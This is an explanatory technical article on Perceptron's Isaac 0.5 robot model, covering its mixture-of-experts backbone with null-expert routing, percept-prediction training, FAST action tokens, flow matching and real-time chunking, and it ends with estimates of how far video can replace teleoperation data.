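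Perceptron intended Mk1 to play a supporting role in robots. It can choose grasp points by marking where in a bin the gripper should take hold, while other software works out the depth, plans the arm's path and sends the motor commands. It can also detect success by checking the camera images after the arm has moved to see whether the box is in the right place, so that the control software can try again if it isn't.

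The third use is sorting teleoperation recordings. Somebody has to find where each attempt begins and ends, discard the failures and label what the operator was doing. Mk1 can do much of this from the video. VentureBeat reports that Perceptron's robotics partners were already using it to turn recordings into training data. This could make each hour of teleoperation more useful, though it doesn't reduce the cost of recording.

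Mk1 could not have steered the arm itself. *Perceptron Mk1* (2026), its listing on the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, gives its possible outputs as text, points, boxes, polygons and video clips, not robot commands. Mk1 was also too slow, because it processes at most two video frames per second and OpenRouter lists a typical response time of 0.62 seconds.

Shrivastava said at the launch that robotics demands "perception, reasoning, and action in one closed loop". Perceptron's earlier models handled perception and reasoning, while other people's software handled action. Mk1 could give the arm at the conveyor a grasp point, but Isaac 0.5 also had to supply the movements.

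## The network and the data it was trained on

Isaac 0.5 converts all its inputs into one sequence of tokens. For the arm at the conveyor, the inputs might be images from the wrist and overhead cameras, the instruction "put the small carton on the left belt", the six joint angles, the gripper's width and the last few commands. Perceptron also includes the time, so the network can tell a new image from one that is half a second old.

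### From cameras to output

A tokenizer splits the instruction into pieces of words, and an image encoder converts the pictures. The robot's readings need rescaling first, because a joint angle of 90 degrees and a gripper opening of 0.08 metres are numbers of very different sizes. Perceptron's *Publish portable Isaac-0.5 artifact*, a note accompanying the model's upload, lists normalisation data, which policies use for this rescaling. After conversion, every token is an equally long list of numbers, so the network can process a joint angle alongside a word.

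Isaac can take in images from one, two or three moments at a time. Two images can show whether a box is sliding or at rest, which a single image can't. Past commands also help. If the arm has received the command to close its gripper but the gripper's width hasn't changed, something is probably in the way.

Images take up most of the sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that each image becomes 256 tokens. Two cameras at three moments would then produce 1,536 tokens, while the instruction, joint readings and past commands might add another 64. Images would account for 96% of the 1,600 tokens, and many of those image tokens would show only bare conveyor.

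The sequence then passes through the backbone, the large network that all of Isaac's tasks share. Each layer has two parts. In the first, attention, a token takes in information from other tokens, so a patch showing the edge of a carton can pick up the word "small" from the instruction. The second, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and contains Isaac's experts.

For most outputs, Isaac generates one token at a time, and each new token depends on the input and on the tokens already generated:

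p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where x is the input sequence and the y's are the output tokens. The same camera images can therefore lead to several kinds of answer. Asked what the label says, Isaac would answer in text. Asked where the carton is, it would give normalised coordinates, perhaps 0.40 across and 0.55 down. It can also report the state of the task, for example that the gripper has hold of the carton but hasn't lifted it. Perceptron supplies fixed output formats for text, pointing, tracking and task state, which means that a warehouse's control software doesn't have to interpret free prose.

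The model can output movements the same way, as FAST tokens, or through a separate component called the Flow expert, which turns the backbone's results into continuous motion.

### Which Qwen model Isaac uses

Perceptron describes the backbone only as a "Qwen-family" vision-language model with 36 billion parameters. Qwen is Alibaba's series of many open-weight models. The tags on Isaac's download page don't list a base model either.

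The arrangement of experts narrows the choice of base model. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026) lists a model with 35 billion parameters and 256 experts, in which each token uses eight experts plus a shared one. This matches Isaac's maximum, as does the earlier Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on which NVIDIA based a system for reading plots of experiments. NVIDIA's *Ising-Calibration-1-35B-A3B* (2026) lists about 35 billion parameters for the earlier model, with about 3 billion active for any one token. Both models were available before Perceptron announced Isaac, so either could be the base. Isaac's extra billion parameters may belong to the parts that produce movements.

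Perceptron doesn't say whether it kept Qwen's trained parameters or only the design. It probably kept the parameters, because Isaac 0.1 was built on a trained Qwen model and starting from random parameters would have discarded what Qwen had learned about language and images.

### How a token reaches its experts

In an ordinary network, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces it with many smaller ones and a router, which is a small grid of learned numbers. The router multiplies the token by this grid to get a score for each expert. It selects the experts with the highest scores, runs the token through them and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. In symbols,

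y = E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token, each Eᵢ is a selected expert and gᵢ is its weight. E_shared is an expert that processes every token, whatever the router selects. The layer adds the result y to the token it received, so the original information also carries on to the next layer.

This makes it possible to enlarge a network without increasing the computation needed for each token. When designing their video generator, Ma and colleagues trained versions with 64, 128 and 256 experts, all with 1.4 billion parameters active per token. Going from 64 to 128 reduced the prediction error considerably, but going to 256 reduced it only a little more, and they chose 128. Isaac may simply have inherited its 256 experts from Qwen. A model that handles text and robot commands as well as video might also have more use for the extra experts, though nobody has tested that on Isaac.

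Isaac's null route lets each token use anywhere from zero to eight routed experts, in addition to the shared expert, which always runs. The usual router gives every token the same number of experts, so a patch of grey conveyor belt takes as much compute as a patch with half a postcode on it.

Perceptron's researchers had already described a way to do this in January 2026. The router calculates one extra score, the null score, which stands for "no expert", and ranks many copies of it alongside the experts' scores. The eight highest scores take the eight places, and any place taken by a copy stays empty, so an expert runs only if its score is higher than the null score. If the null score for a patch of belt is 2.0 and only two experts score higher, at 2.6 and 2.2, those two run and the other six places stay empty. The router then rescales their weights to add up to 1, which gives about 0.6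 and 0.4. For a patch of the label, the null score might be so low that all eight places go to experts.

Left to itself, a router would have little reason to leave places empty, because more experts usually reduce the error. Training therefore includes a penalty for uneven use:

L_balance = (N + M) · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

N is the number of real experts, M is the number of null copies, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to option i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that option. The penalty pushes the router to use all N + M options about equally. If half of the options are null, about half of the selections end up null, but the router still determines which tokens go to null copies.

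### How much computation the null route saves

If Isaac's tokens used three routed experts on average instead of eight, each layer would make 4,800 routed expert calculations for the 1,600-token sequence instead of 12,800. The shared expert adds 1,600 in both cases, so the total would fall from 14,400 to 6,400, a 56% reduction. This assumes that the shared expert is the same size as the others, as it is in the sample settings that Keras' *Qwen3_5MoeBackbone model* gives for this type of network.

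The saving for the whole model is much smaller, because the null route doesn't reduce the work done by attention and the other fixed parts. In the same settings, an ordinary expert has three grids of 2,048 by 512 numbers, or about 3.1 million parameters. NVIDIA's documentation for *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists 40 language layers. With 256 experts in each, the experts total about 32 billion parameters, which is consistent with a 35-billion-parameter model. Dropping five experts per layer would save about 630 million of the roughly 3 billion parameters active for each token. If Isaac has the same dimensions, using an average of three experts would therefore cut its total computation by roughly a fifth.

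It doesn't save memory either, because the computer has to keep all 256 experts loaded in case the next token uses any of them.

Perceptron hasn't said how many experts Isaac uses per token on average. Three is only an example, and earlier experiments suggest it may be too low.

### Where null experts came from

The term comes from *AdaMoE*, a paper on language models by Zeng, Miao and colleagues (2024). They looked at Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts and sends each token to two. For some tokens, the router put more than half of its probability on a single expert. For others, it took more than two experts to reach half. Two experts were therefore too many for some tokens and too few for others.

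They added null experts to Mixtral's router and fine-tuned the model. On a set of difficult science questions, it scored 89.2%, compared with 87.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, and used about 14.5% less computation. Across six sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.4% with 15% less computation, and each token used an average of 1.66 experts. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the six sets.

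This experiment resembles Isaac's case in that Mixtral was already a trained mixture of experts, as the likely Qwen bases are. Zeng and colleagues only had to extend Mixtral's router to cover the null experts.

Null experts also avoid the problem that Shrivastava and Aghajanyan had with their layer-skipping router at Meta. Each token's route depends only on that token's own scores, so routing can work the same way during training and use.

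### Perceptron's experiment with images and text

At Perceptron, Shrivastava and Aghajanyan returned to the problem with Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026). Weight sparsity saves computation by having each token use only some of the experts, and data sparsity saves it by having each expert process only some of the tokens. The team wanted to know whether a model learns more from the same amount of computation if it uses both.

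The team started with two Qwen3 language models, of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and trained them on images and text for 20,000 steps. The team then converted each into a mixture of 64 experts and reset 30% of the feed-forward parameters to random values.

In the first test, every version used two experts per token on average, so the expected computation was the same, but the number of places ranged from two to twelve. With two places and no null copies, each token used exactly two experts. With four places, half of the selections were null on average, and a token could use from zero to four experts. Each run covered about 52 billion tokens.

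The training error fell steadily as the share of null selections rose, but scores on ten image-and-text benchmarks peaked when about half of the selections were null. With three-quarters null, the scores were worse than with none. Kilian and colleagues suspect that so many null copies take up too much of the router's probability, so that it can still learn whether a token needs an expert but gets worse at learning which one.

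The example of three experts out of eight would make 62.5% of Isaac's selections null, which lies between the best setting in the test and one that did harm. On this evidence, an average of four would be safer, and it would save about a sixth of the total computation by the estimate above. However, Isaac is larger than the tested model and has four times as many experts, so its best setting may be different.

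For a longer test, the team trained two versions of the larger model on about 209 billion tokens. Both had about 18.7 billion parameters and used four experts per token on average. The table compares them with Isaac 0.2, a conventional network that Perceptron trained with the same recipe.

| Type of test | Isaac 0.2 | Exactly four experts | Zero to eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at objects | 70.7 | 75.7 | 76.4 |
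| Reading text and charts | 83.6 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.9 |
| General questions about images | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.2 |

The null experts helped in all four groups, by a modest 0.6 to 2.1 points, and required no extra computation on average. For pointing, the skill a gripper needs most, the switch to a mixture of experts added 5 points and the null experts added less than 1. On ERQA, a test in the general group from Google DeepMind's robotics team about reasoning in physical scenes, the version with null experts scored lower than the one without, at 39.4 versus 40.6.

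The team also looked at which tokens went without experts. Images made up about three-quarters of the tokens and, without null experts, used the same share of the expert computation. In the version with twelve places, text used about 60% of the expert computation, although the router was given no labels showing which tokens were text. Within an image, plain background got less computation than objects did. The distribution also depended on the prompt, and when the task was to outline one thing in a picture, computation was concentrated on that thing and most other patches got little.

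This behaviour would suit a camera above a conveyor, where the postcode would get eight experts and the empty belt none. It could also go wrong in a warehouse, because the edge of a clear plastic bag looks a lot like background. Kilian and colleagues first tried experts that returned the token unchanged, but within a few hundred steps the model had learned to send nearly all its image tokens to them. Null experts, which contribute nothing to the output, didn't have this problem.

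None of these models received joint readings or robot commands. Perceptron says Isaac can also vary the computation for those tokens, but it hasn't published measurements of how it does so. A joint angle that has barely changed may need as little computation as a patch of belt, or it may show that the arm is stuck.

### The training data

Perceptron gives four totals for Isaac's training: one million hours of general video (about 114 years), 100,000 hours of robot experience, more than 35 robot systems and three trillion tokens. The robot experience is ten times what Physical Intelligence recorded for π0, and three trillion tokens is about 14 times the longest run in the experiment with null experts.

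Isaac must have processed most of its training video coarsely. If Perceptron had used every hour once and devoted all three trillion tokens to video, each second would have received about 760 tokens. Chameleon, the founders' earlier model at Meta, used 1,024 for a single image. Some of Isaac's tokens also went to text and other material, so the video received even fewer. Isaac must therefore compress its images heavily or skip most frames, and it probably does both. Cameras commonly record 30 frames a second, and a model that skips most of them can miss a brief event, such as a box slipping out of a gripper.

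Perceptron doesn't say how much of the 100,000 hours of robot experience is egocentric video, UMI data or teleoperation data. UMI recordings need no robot, so a company could reasonably count them as robot experience or leave them out. The breakdown matters to anyone who wants to repeat the training, because an hour of teleoperation costs far more than an hour of UMI data. The number of robot systems also doesn't show how the hours are divided among them. A dataset with 50,000 hours from one popular arm and ten hours from each of thirty others would still count as 31 systems.

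Hours are also a poor guide to how much the model learned from each source, because developers often repeat scarce data and use only part of what is plentiful. There are ten hours of general video for every hour of robot experience, but Perceptron doesn't say in what proportions the two were used in training, or where the footage came from.

Many robot models learn from images and text first and from robot recordings later, but Perceptron trained Isaac on video understanding, pointing, task progress and robot movement together "from the beginning". If Isaac does start from a trained Qwen model, that phrase must refer to the start of Perceptron's own training, since Qwen had already learned language and images. Training probably had at least two stages, because the planned release includes a base version and another that can produce actions. Perceptron doesn't say how long each stage lasted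 or whether the mixture of data changed between them.

Training on everything at once should reduce the forgetting that the Galaxea Team described. If examples of reading labels keep appearing among the robot recordings, any change that harms label reading immediately raises the training error. But the tasks also compete for the same parameters, as speech and text did in Aghajanyan's experiments at Meta.

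### Predicting what will have changed

When a video has no robot commands to imitate, Isaac learns from it by predicting a future percept, a compact description of how the scene will soon change. This can include which object moved, the objects' relative positions, whether there was contact, whether a grasp held and what stage the task has reached.

The training error for this task is

L_percept = E[ ℓ( g_θ(o_≤t), z_t+Δ ) ]

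where o_≤t stands for the observations up to time t, and g_θ is the network, which predicts the percept from them. z_t+Δ is the actual percept at a later time, ℓ measures how far the prediction was from it, and E is the average over the training examples.

The correct answers come from the video. For example, a clip might show a gripper picking up a box from a belt. Isaac receives the frames up to the moment the gripper's fingers touch the box. A later frame, perhaps a second on, shows the box hanging from the gripper above the belt. The percept for that frame would record that the box moved and is no longer on the belt, that the grasp held, and that the task has gone from gripping to lifting. Isaac has to predict this percept without seeing the later frame.

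Perceptron doesn't specify the error measure ℓ, but a common choice for yes-or-no facts is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If Isaac assigned a 90% chance that the grasp would hold, and it held, the error would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the box slipped, the error would be −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. To keep the average error low, the network has to detect features that distinguish good grasps from bad ones, such as a finger too near the corner. The same backbone produces Isaac's movements, so the movement part can use those features too.

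Failed attempts are as useful for training as successful ones because the model predicts percepts. It learns what a bad grip looks like from a recording of a dropped box, whereas a policy that imitates the recording learns to drop boxes.

The method depends on accurate percepts, and Perceptron says only that it derives them from later frames. People can't label a million hours of video, so another model probably did most of the labelling. Mk1 is an obvious candidate because it can judge from camera images whether a robot has succeeded. Isaac would then learn any systematic mistakes the labelling model made. For example, if that model often mistook a hand hovering behind a box for a hand holding it, Isaac would learn to expect contact where there was none.

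A second limitation is that the prediction in the formula depends on what has happened so far, but not on what the robot or person will do next. Someone who has just gripped a box may lift it, push it or let go, and Isaac can only learn which is likely. That is useful, but a robot can't directly determine from it which of two movements would work better.

### Percepts and pixels

Some developers have their models predict the future images themselves. 1X, which makes humanoid robots, trained a model that takes a robot's commands and generates video of what its cameras should then record, along with values for the state of the task. 1X can therefore compare two policies by generating the results of each one's movements. Isaac's percept prediction, as Perceptron describes it, doesn't take planned movements as input, so it couldn't be used for this comparison.

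Predicting pixels also makes full use of ordinary video. The Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* describes a Harvard team that trained a robot model on internet video because text contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves. With pixel prediction, nobody has to decide in advance which changes to record. A generated video of a lifted box could show a crushed corner or a leaking bottle, while a list of percepts with no entry for damage would miss both. An engineer can also watch the video and see where the prediction goes wrong.

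Generating video takes a lot of computation, because the model has to produce details such as the print on the packing tape and the reflections on the floor, even though neither affects the grasp. Ma and colleagues note that a high-resolution video can exceed a million tokens, and that a generator of their type processes the whole sequence repeatedly as it removes noise. Isaac's percepts leave out these irrelevant visual details, which is a good reason to prefer them for a model that has to keep an arm moving, provided that they include the details needed to control the arm.

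Perceptron has not published a comparison of Isaac trained with and without percept prediction, so it is still unclear whether percept prediction improves control. The nearest evidence comes from GR00T N1.5, which was trained to predict a compact summary of the coming scene and handled unfamiliar objects better than its predecessor. But NVIDIA had also changed other parts of the model, and the summary was a set of numbers learned by the network rather than a list of facts about contact and grasps. Perceptron's own experiments with different amounts of video can't answer the question either if every version used the percept loss. They could show that a million hours of video helps, but not whether the benefit came from predicting percepts or from answering questions about the footage.

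## How Isaac 0.5 produces robot movements

Isaac 0.5 can write an action chunk as FAST tokens, one at a time like words, or use its Flow expert to produce all the movements at once as continuous numbers. Tokens make training easier, but continuous numbers are usually faster to produce. Either way, a large model can easily take longer than the fiftieth of a second between commands, so Isaac computes its next movements while the arm is still carrying out the previous ones.

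### Writing movements as FAST tokens

RT-2's method of writing every number as a word takes 350 tokens for one second of the conveyor arm's movement. Most of those tokens add almost no information beyond the tokens before them.

The redundancy harms training as well as speed. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed this with a toy problem, training a small network to draw a smooth curve through four given points. They changed only the number of samples per curve, from 25 to 800. With one token per sample, the error rose steeply as the samples got closer together, until the network just repeated the first value. A network learns from the information each token adds to the tokens before it. When the samples are very close together, each token adds almost none, and copying the previous one is almost always right.

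Their remedy was to compress the chunk before the network has to learn it, much as JPEG compresses a photograph. FAST (Frequency-space Action Sequence Tokenization) first rescales the commands for each joint so that all but the most extreme 2% lie between −1 and 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform to each joint separately:

C_k = s_k · Σ aₙ · cos[π(2n + 1)k / 2H], summed over n = 0, …, H − 1

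Here aₙ is one joint's command at step n of a chunk with H steps, and s_k is a fixed scaling factor. C_k measures how much of the movement consists of a wave with k half-cycles. Coefficients with low k describe the joint's broad sweep, and those with high k describe jitter and sudden jumps.

FAST multiplies these coefficients by a constant, which was 10 in the team's single-dataset experiments, and rounds them to whole numbers. Suppose a joint moves steadily from −0.7 to 0.7 in eight commands. Its coefficients become 0, −13, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so two nonzero numbers represent all eight commands. Reversing the calculation gives −0.68, −0.53, −0.31, −0.10, 0.10, 0.31, 0.53 and 0.68. The largest error is about 0.03 on a scale two units wide.

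The last step compresses the zeros. FAST puts the coefficients for all joints into one list, with the slowest waves first, and applies byte-pair encoding, the method that language models use to merge common letter combinations into tokens. A run of zeros or a pattern that two joints often make together can become a single token. Because the slow waves come first, the network predicts the overall shape of a movement before its details, and Pertsch and colleagues found that this made the robot's behaviour more stable. When they left out the merging step, policies performed worse, though still better than with one token per number.

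The saving grows with the command rate, as the average token counts for one second of movement show:

| Recordings | Numbers per command | Commands per second | One token per number | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2, one arm | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID, one arm | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table, one arm | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts, two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

FAST needs roughly 30 tokens per arm for each second of movement, almost regardless of the command rate. The conveyor arm should therefore need about 30 tokens, compared with 350 for RT-2's method.

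Policies trained with one token per number made no progress on the table and shirt tasks, while policies trained with FAST learned both. The team then trained a FAST version of π0 on the same mixture of about 10,000 hours of data as the original, and it matched the original's performance with a fifth of the GPU hours. Separately, the team trained both kinds of π0 on the DROID recordings alone and tested them on unfamiliar tables. The FAST version followed instructions more closely than the flow-matching version, which often ignored them.

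Isaac has a vocabulary of 2,048 FAST tokens, separate from its text vocabulary. Pertsch and colleagues used 1,024 for each single-dataset tokenizer, but a larger vocabulary can hold more patterns, which makes sense for a model trained on more than 35 robot systems. Perceptron may have used a ready-made tokenizer such as FAST+, which Pertsch's team trained on about a million one-second chunks from many kinds of robot. FAST+ at least halved the number of tokens on robots outside its training data. Perceptron uploaded the model with a FAST processor, the program that converts between tokens and movements, but it hasn't said how many tokens Isaac needs for a typical chunk.

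### Turning noise into a movement

FAST was slow to run. On an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, the FAST version of π0 took about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, while the original took about 100. The FAST version had to generate 30 to 60 tokens in sequence, each with a language model of 2 billion parameters. The original used flow matching, which took ten steps through an action expert of 300 million parameters.

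Training for flow matching starts with a recorded chunk A and an equally long list of random numbers ε. The two are mixed in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recording. The network v receives the mixture, the robot's observations o and the value of τ, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recording:

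L = E ‖v(A^τ, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖²

When the robot is running, there is no recording to aim at. The model starts from fresh noise and follows the network's predictions in n small steps:

A^(τ + 1/n) = A^τ + (1/n) · v(A^τ, o, τ)

For example, if the recorded gripper width is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0, the mixture halfway between them is 0.6, and the correct prediction is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. If 0.2 is the only sensible width in this situation, a well-trained network using five steps will start at 1.0 and subtract 0.16 each time, giving 0.84, 0.68, 0.52, 0.36 and 0.20. The network updates all the numbers in the chunk at each step, so a longer chunk doesn't need more steps. *π0* (2024) describes an action expert in which each command in the chunk can use information from all the others, which helps the elbow's movements fit the wrist's.

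Isaac 0.5 starts from noise because recordings often contain several good movements for the same situation. If half the operators steered around a crate on the left and half on the right, a network trained to give its single best estimate would average the two and drive the arm into the crate. With flow matching, different starting noise leads to different routes, and the later steps pull the whole chunk towards one of them.

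In Isaac, the backbone processes the images, the instruction and the robot's readings. The states it computes, which are lists of numbers for those tokens, then guide what Perceptron calls a dedicated Flow expert and a 36-block diffusion transformer. A diffusion transformer has attention and feed-forward layers like a language model, but it takes in a noisy chunk and helps turn it into a clean one. Perceptron doesn't explain how the Flow expert and the transformer divide the work, or give their size or the number of steps. The number of steps affects speed, because if each step runs the whole transformer, ten steps require 360 passes through a block.

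Starting from pure noise is also somewhat wasteful, since a robot's next movement usually resembles its last one. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that starts from the commands the robot has just carried out and learns to transform them into the next chunk. Isaac also takes past commands as input, but nothing in Perceptron's description suggests that it generates new ones by starting from them.

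### Why Isaac has both outputs

A model that will control the arm by flow matching can still benefit from learning FAST tokens. Physical Intelligence trained a version of π0.5 with both. Learning to predict the tokens taught the backbone about motor control quickly, and a 300-million-parameter action expert used that knowledge to produce continuous movements. To keep the backbone from forgetting what it already knew, the company blocked the expert's corrections from reaching it, a method the Galaxea Team criticised.

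*π*0.6* (2025) describes a later model trained the same way. It has a larger action expert, with 860 million parameters, and outputs 50 commands a second. The action expert doesn't receive the FAST tokens as input, so the model can control the robot without generating them.

Isaac could work the same way, using tokens mainly for learning and the Flow expert for control. Perceptron hasn't said whether the Flow expert's corrections reach the backbone. It also hasn't published a comparison of the two outputs on the same task, so a team that fine-tunes Isaac will have to try both.

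Token-based control has become more practical since the first FAST experiments. *FASTer* (2025) introduced a learned tokenizer and generated tokens in blocks instead of singly. Software has also improved. *Real-Time Inference on Thor & RTX*, a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, lists 2.39 milliseconds per token for π0-FAST on an RTX 5090, so 30 tokens take about 72 milliseconds, not counting image processing. Flow matching is still faster, as the same software runs π0.5 in 17.58 milliseconds on the same card.

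### Moving while the model computes

By the time a model has finished a chunk, the image it worked from is out of date. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measure this delay in commands:

d = ⌊δ / Δt⌋

where δ is the time the policy takes to produce a chunk, Δt is the time between commands, and the brackets mean rounding down. At 50 commands a second, Δt is 20 milliseconds. If the computation takes 200 milliseconds, d is 10, so ten movements are already committed before the new chunk can have any effect.

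Suppose the conveyor arm works with chunks of 25 commands, or half a second, and has this delay of ten commands. (These figures are again illustrative, not Isaac's.) The simplest solution is to carry out the whole chunk and then wait for the next. The arm would move for half a second and then stop for a fifth of a second, so it would stand still 29% of the time. The pauses would also make its movement less like the smooth motion in its training recordings.

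Computing the next chunk early avoids the pauses but can make the arm jerk. If the old chunk takes the arm around the left of a crate and the new one takes it around the right, the arm has to move sideways suddenly when it switches. Averaging the two chunks makes the path smoother but sends the arm straight towards the crate.

Real-time chunking (RTC) makes the new chunk continue the old one. In the example, the computation starts after command 15, using an image taken at that moment, and the new chunk covers commands 16 to 40. The arm will carry out the old chunk's commands 16 to 25 during the computation, so the model keeps those ten fixed and generates commands 26 to 40 to fit them. Command 26 is ready just as the arm needs it. If the fixed commands take the arm left around the crate, the new ones therefore tend to continue left.

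The 2025 method does this without retraining the policy. At every flow step, it estimates the finished chunk, compares that estimate with the old commands and nudges the result towards them. The committed commands get full weight. Later commands that both chunks cover get less and less weight, because the new image may give a reason to change them. Commands beyond the end of the old chunk are unconstrained. Calculating the nudge raised π0.5's computation time on an RTX 4090 from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

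In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, real-time chunking handled delay better than the alternatives. Black and colleagues also ran 480 attempts on two-armed robots, which plugged in network cables, folded clothes, made a bed, put dishes in a sink and lit a candle with a match. They repeated the tests with an extra 100 and 200 milliseconds of delay, for total delays of about 11 and 16 commands. Real-time chunking completed tasks at the same rate regardless of the added delay, while the stop-and-wait method got steadily slower. With either extra delay, averaging made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

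Real-time chunking beat stop-and-wait even after the team subtracted the pauses, because the robot made fewer mistakes and spent less time retrying. It was faster by a statistically significant margin only in the tests with added delays, which matter most for a model as large as Isaac.

Later in 2025, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed the extra calculation by preparing the policy for delay during training. They picked a random delay d for each example and gave the network the first d recorded commands without any noise. The network then had to generate only the rest:

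L = E Σ ‖vᵢ − (aᵢ − εᵢ)‖², summed over i ≥ d

where i counts the commands in the chunk from zero. During use, the commands still to come from the old chunk take the place of the recorded ones, so generation needs no nudging.

In simulation, this training-time version did better than the original at delays of two or more steps and very slightly worse at zero or one. The team then fine-tuned π0.6, a successor to π0.5, to build cardboard boxes and make espresso, with training delays of up to ten commands, or 200 milliseconds. The two versions had similar success rates and speeds, and both were faster than stop-and-wait. With the model running on a remote NVIDIA H100 processor, the total delay averaged 108 milliseconds for the training-time version and 135 for the original.

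The training-time version is less flexible because developers have to choose the range of delays before training, and the model uses only the committed commands from the old chunk, not the ones planned after them. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) restores some of that flexibility by adding a stretch of soft guidance between the committed commands and the free ones.

Perceptron lists Isaac as "RTC-trained" and says it predicts each chunk while the previous one is running, using the latest observation and the commands already issued. This suggests it uses the training-time version of RTC. The model card doesn't give the range of delays used in training, which a factory would need to know. If training covered delays of up to ten commands and a slow network pushed the real delay to 14, Isaac would be working outside its training conditions.

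Real-time chunking keeps the arm moving smoothly, but it doesn't make the arm react sooner. In the example, the model takes a new image every 15 commands and responds to it ten commands later. If a carton starts to slide just after one image, the arm may follow its old plan for 25 more commands, or half a second. A carton sliding at half a metre per second would move 25 centimetres in that time.

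### Past commands, past images and mistakes

Isaac's other additions give the model more information about what has just happened. In Perceptron's comparison of nine models, Isaac is the only one that takes previous actions as input. Perceptron counts this separately from real-time chunking, which is reasonable because chunking supplies commands that the arm is about to carry out, while a history contains commands from before the image. Together with the joint readings, a history can show whether the arm moved as commanded.

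Giving the model a history of commands also carries a known risk, which the toy problem with the curves illustrates. Robot recordings are smooth, so a model can predict the next command fairly well by continuing the last few and mostly ignoring the camera. Its held-out action loss would still be respectable, since the past commands in a recording come from a competent operator. On a live robot, the past commands come from the model itself, so an arm that has begun to drift could keep drifting. To rule this out, Perceptron would have to compare versions with and without past commands in closed-loop tests, and it has published no such comparison.

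Isaac uses one to three observation steps. Six of the other eight models in the comparison list a single step or "1+", while Octo uses two and π0.7, a closed model, uses up to six per camera. How much three images help depends on the time between them, which Perceptron doesn't give. Images a fiftieth of a second apart would cover 40 milliseconds, enough to estimate the speed of a belt. Images a second apart would cover two seconds and might include the moment when a box slipped. Neither would be enough for a robot that has to remember which of twenty cartons it has scanned, unless other software keeps track.

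Docca describes RoboTTT, a model and training method from NVIDIA that lets a policy use a history of images and movements about a thousand times longer than other leading policies can. Perceptron hasn't reported any test of whether Isaac does better with three steps than with one, so it is hard to say how much a longer history would help.

Mistake modelling is the least clear of these features, because Perceptron credits Isaac and π0.7 with it but doesn't define the term. It could mean that the training data includes failed attempts marked as failures, so that the model learns to recognise a bad grasp without learning to imitate it. It could also mean that the model trains on recordings in which an operator makes an error and then recovers. These recordings would be especially useful for the conveyor arm that drifts two centimetres off course, because ordinary demonstrations rarely show how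 to get back. Perceptron's only evidence is a "Yes" in the comparison. A convincing test would be to push the box or the arm during a task and count how often the robot recovers, with and without this training.

### How fast Isaac runs

Perceptron describes Isaac's control as "real-time", but the model card gives no latency or control rate. It is hard to infer the model's speed from the term alone, because real-time chunking can keep an arm moving at 50 commands a second even when each chunk takes 200 milliseconds to generate.

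The forum post lists π0.5, a smaller model, at 57 Hz on an RTX 5090. This is the number of times the model runs per second, with each run producing a whole chunk, rather than the number of motor commands. A robot also has delays outside the model. In tests by Black and colleagues, π0.5 with real-time chunking took 97 milliseconds to compute a chunk, but the network connection, image resizing and other work raised the total to 109 milliseconds for a stationary robot and 139 for a mobile one.

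If Isaac has the dimensions of its likely Qwen base, about 3 billion parameters are active for each token. Processing the 1,600 input tokens in the earlier example would then take roughly 10 trillion arithmetic operations, or somewhat fewer with the null route. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would need about a tenth of a second. At 50 commands a second, the arm would carry out five commands before the Flow expert could begin its first step.

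## How much robot data a million hours of video can replace

To find out how far cheap video can replace expensive robot data, Perceptron trained Isaac on a grid of mixtures of general video, egocentric video, UMI data and teleoperation data, and measured each version's held-out action loss. A mixture with a lot of video and little teleoperation data can reach the same loss as one with less video and more teleoperation data. Perceptron plotted video hours against teleoperation hours and drew contours connecting the mixtures with equal loss.

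To reach a loss of 2.50, a model trained on 1,000 hours of general video needs about 5,900 hours of teleoperation data, while one trained on a million hours of video needs about 28. Perceptron calls this a 210-fold reduction. One operator recording 40 hours a week would take almost three years to produce 5,900 hours, and less than a week to produce 28.

The model card doesn't give the formula behind the contours, the model sizes, the number of training runs or any margin of error. The two endpoints still allow some useful arithmetic.

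### What an hour of video is worth

Going from 1,000 hours of video to one million takes three tenfold steps. If the contour is a straight line on logarithmic axes, each step divides the teleoperation needed by the same factor, the cube root of 210, or about 5.9. Written as a formula,

T ≈ 5,900 · (V / 1,000)^−0.77

where V is the number of hours of general video and T is the number of hours of teleoperation.

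Increasing the video from 1,000 to 1 million hours replaces 5,872 hours of teleoperation, an average of about 170 extra hours of video for each hour saved. The savings per hour of video fall steeply over that range, because each step adds ten times as much video as the one before and has less teleoperation left to replace.

Whether a step is worth taking depends on the prices of teleoperation and video. For illustration, the last column of the table assumes $100 for an hour of teleoperation, including the operator, robot and workspace, and ten cents for an hour of video. Ten cents is close to what the computation alone might cost. Isaac's three trillion training tokens work out to three million per hour of video. At six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, with about 3 billion parameters active, an hour of video takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A processor that sustains 400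 trillion operations a second would finish in just over two minutes, for about nine cents if it rents for $2.50 an hour.

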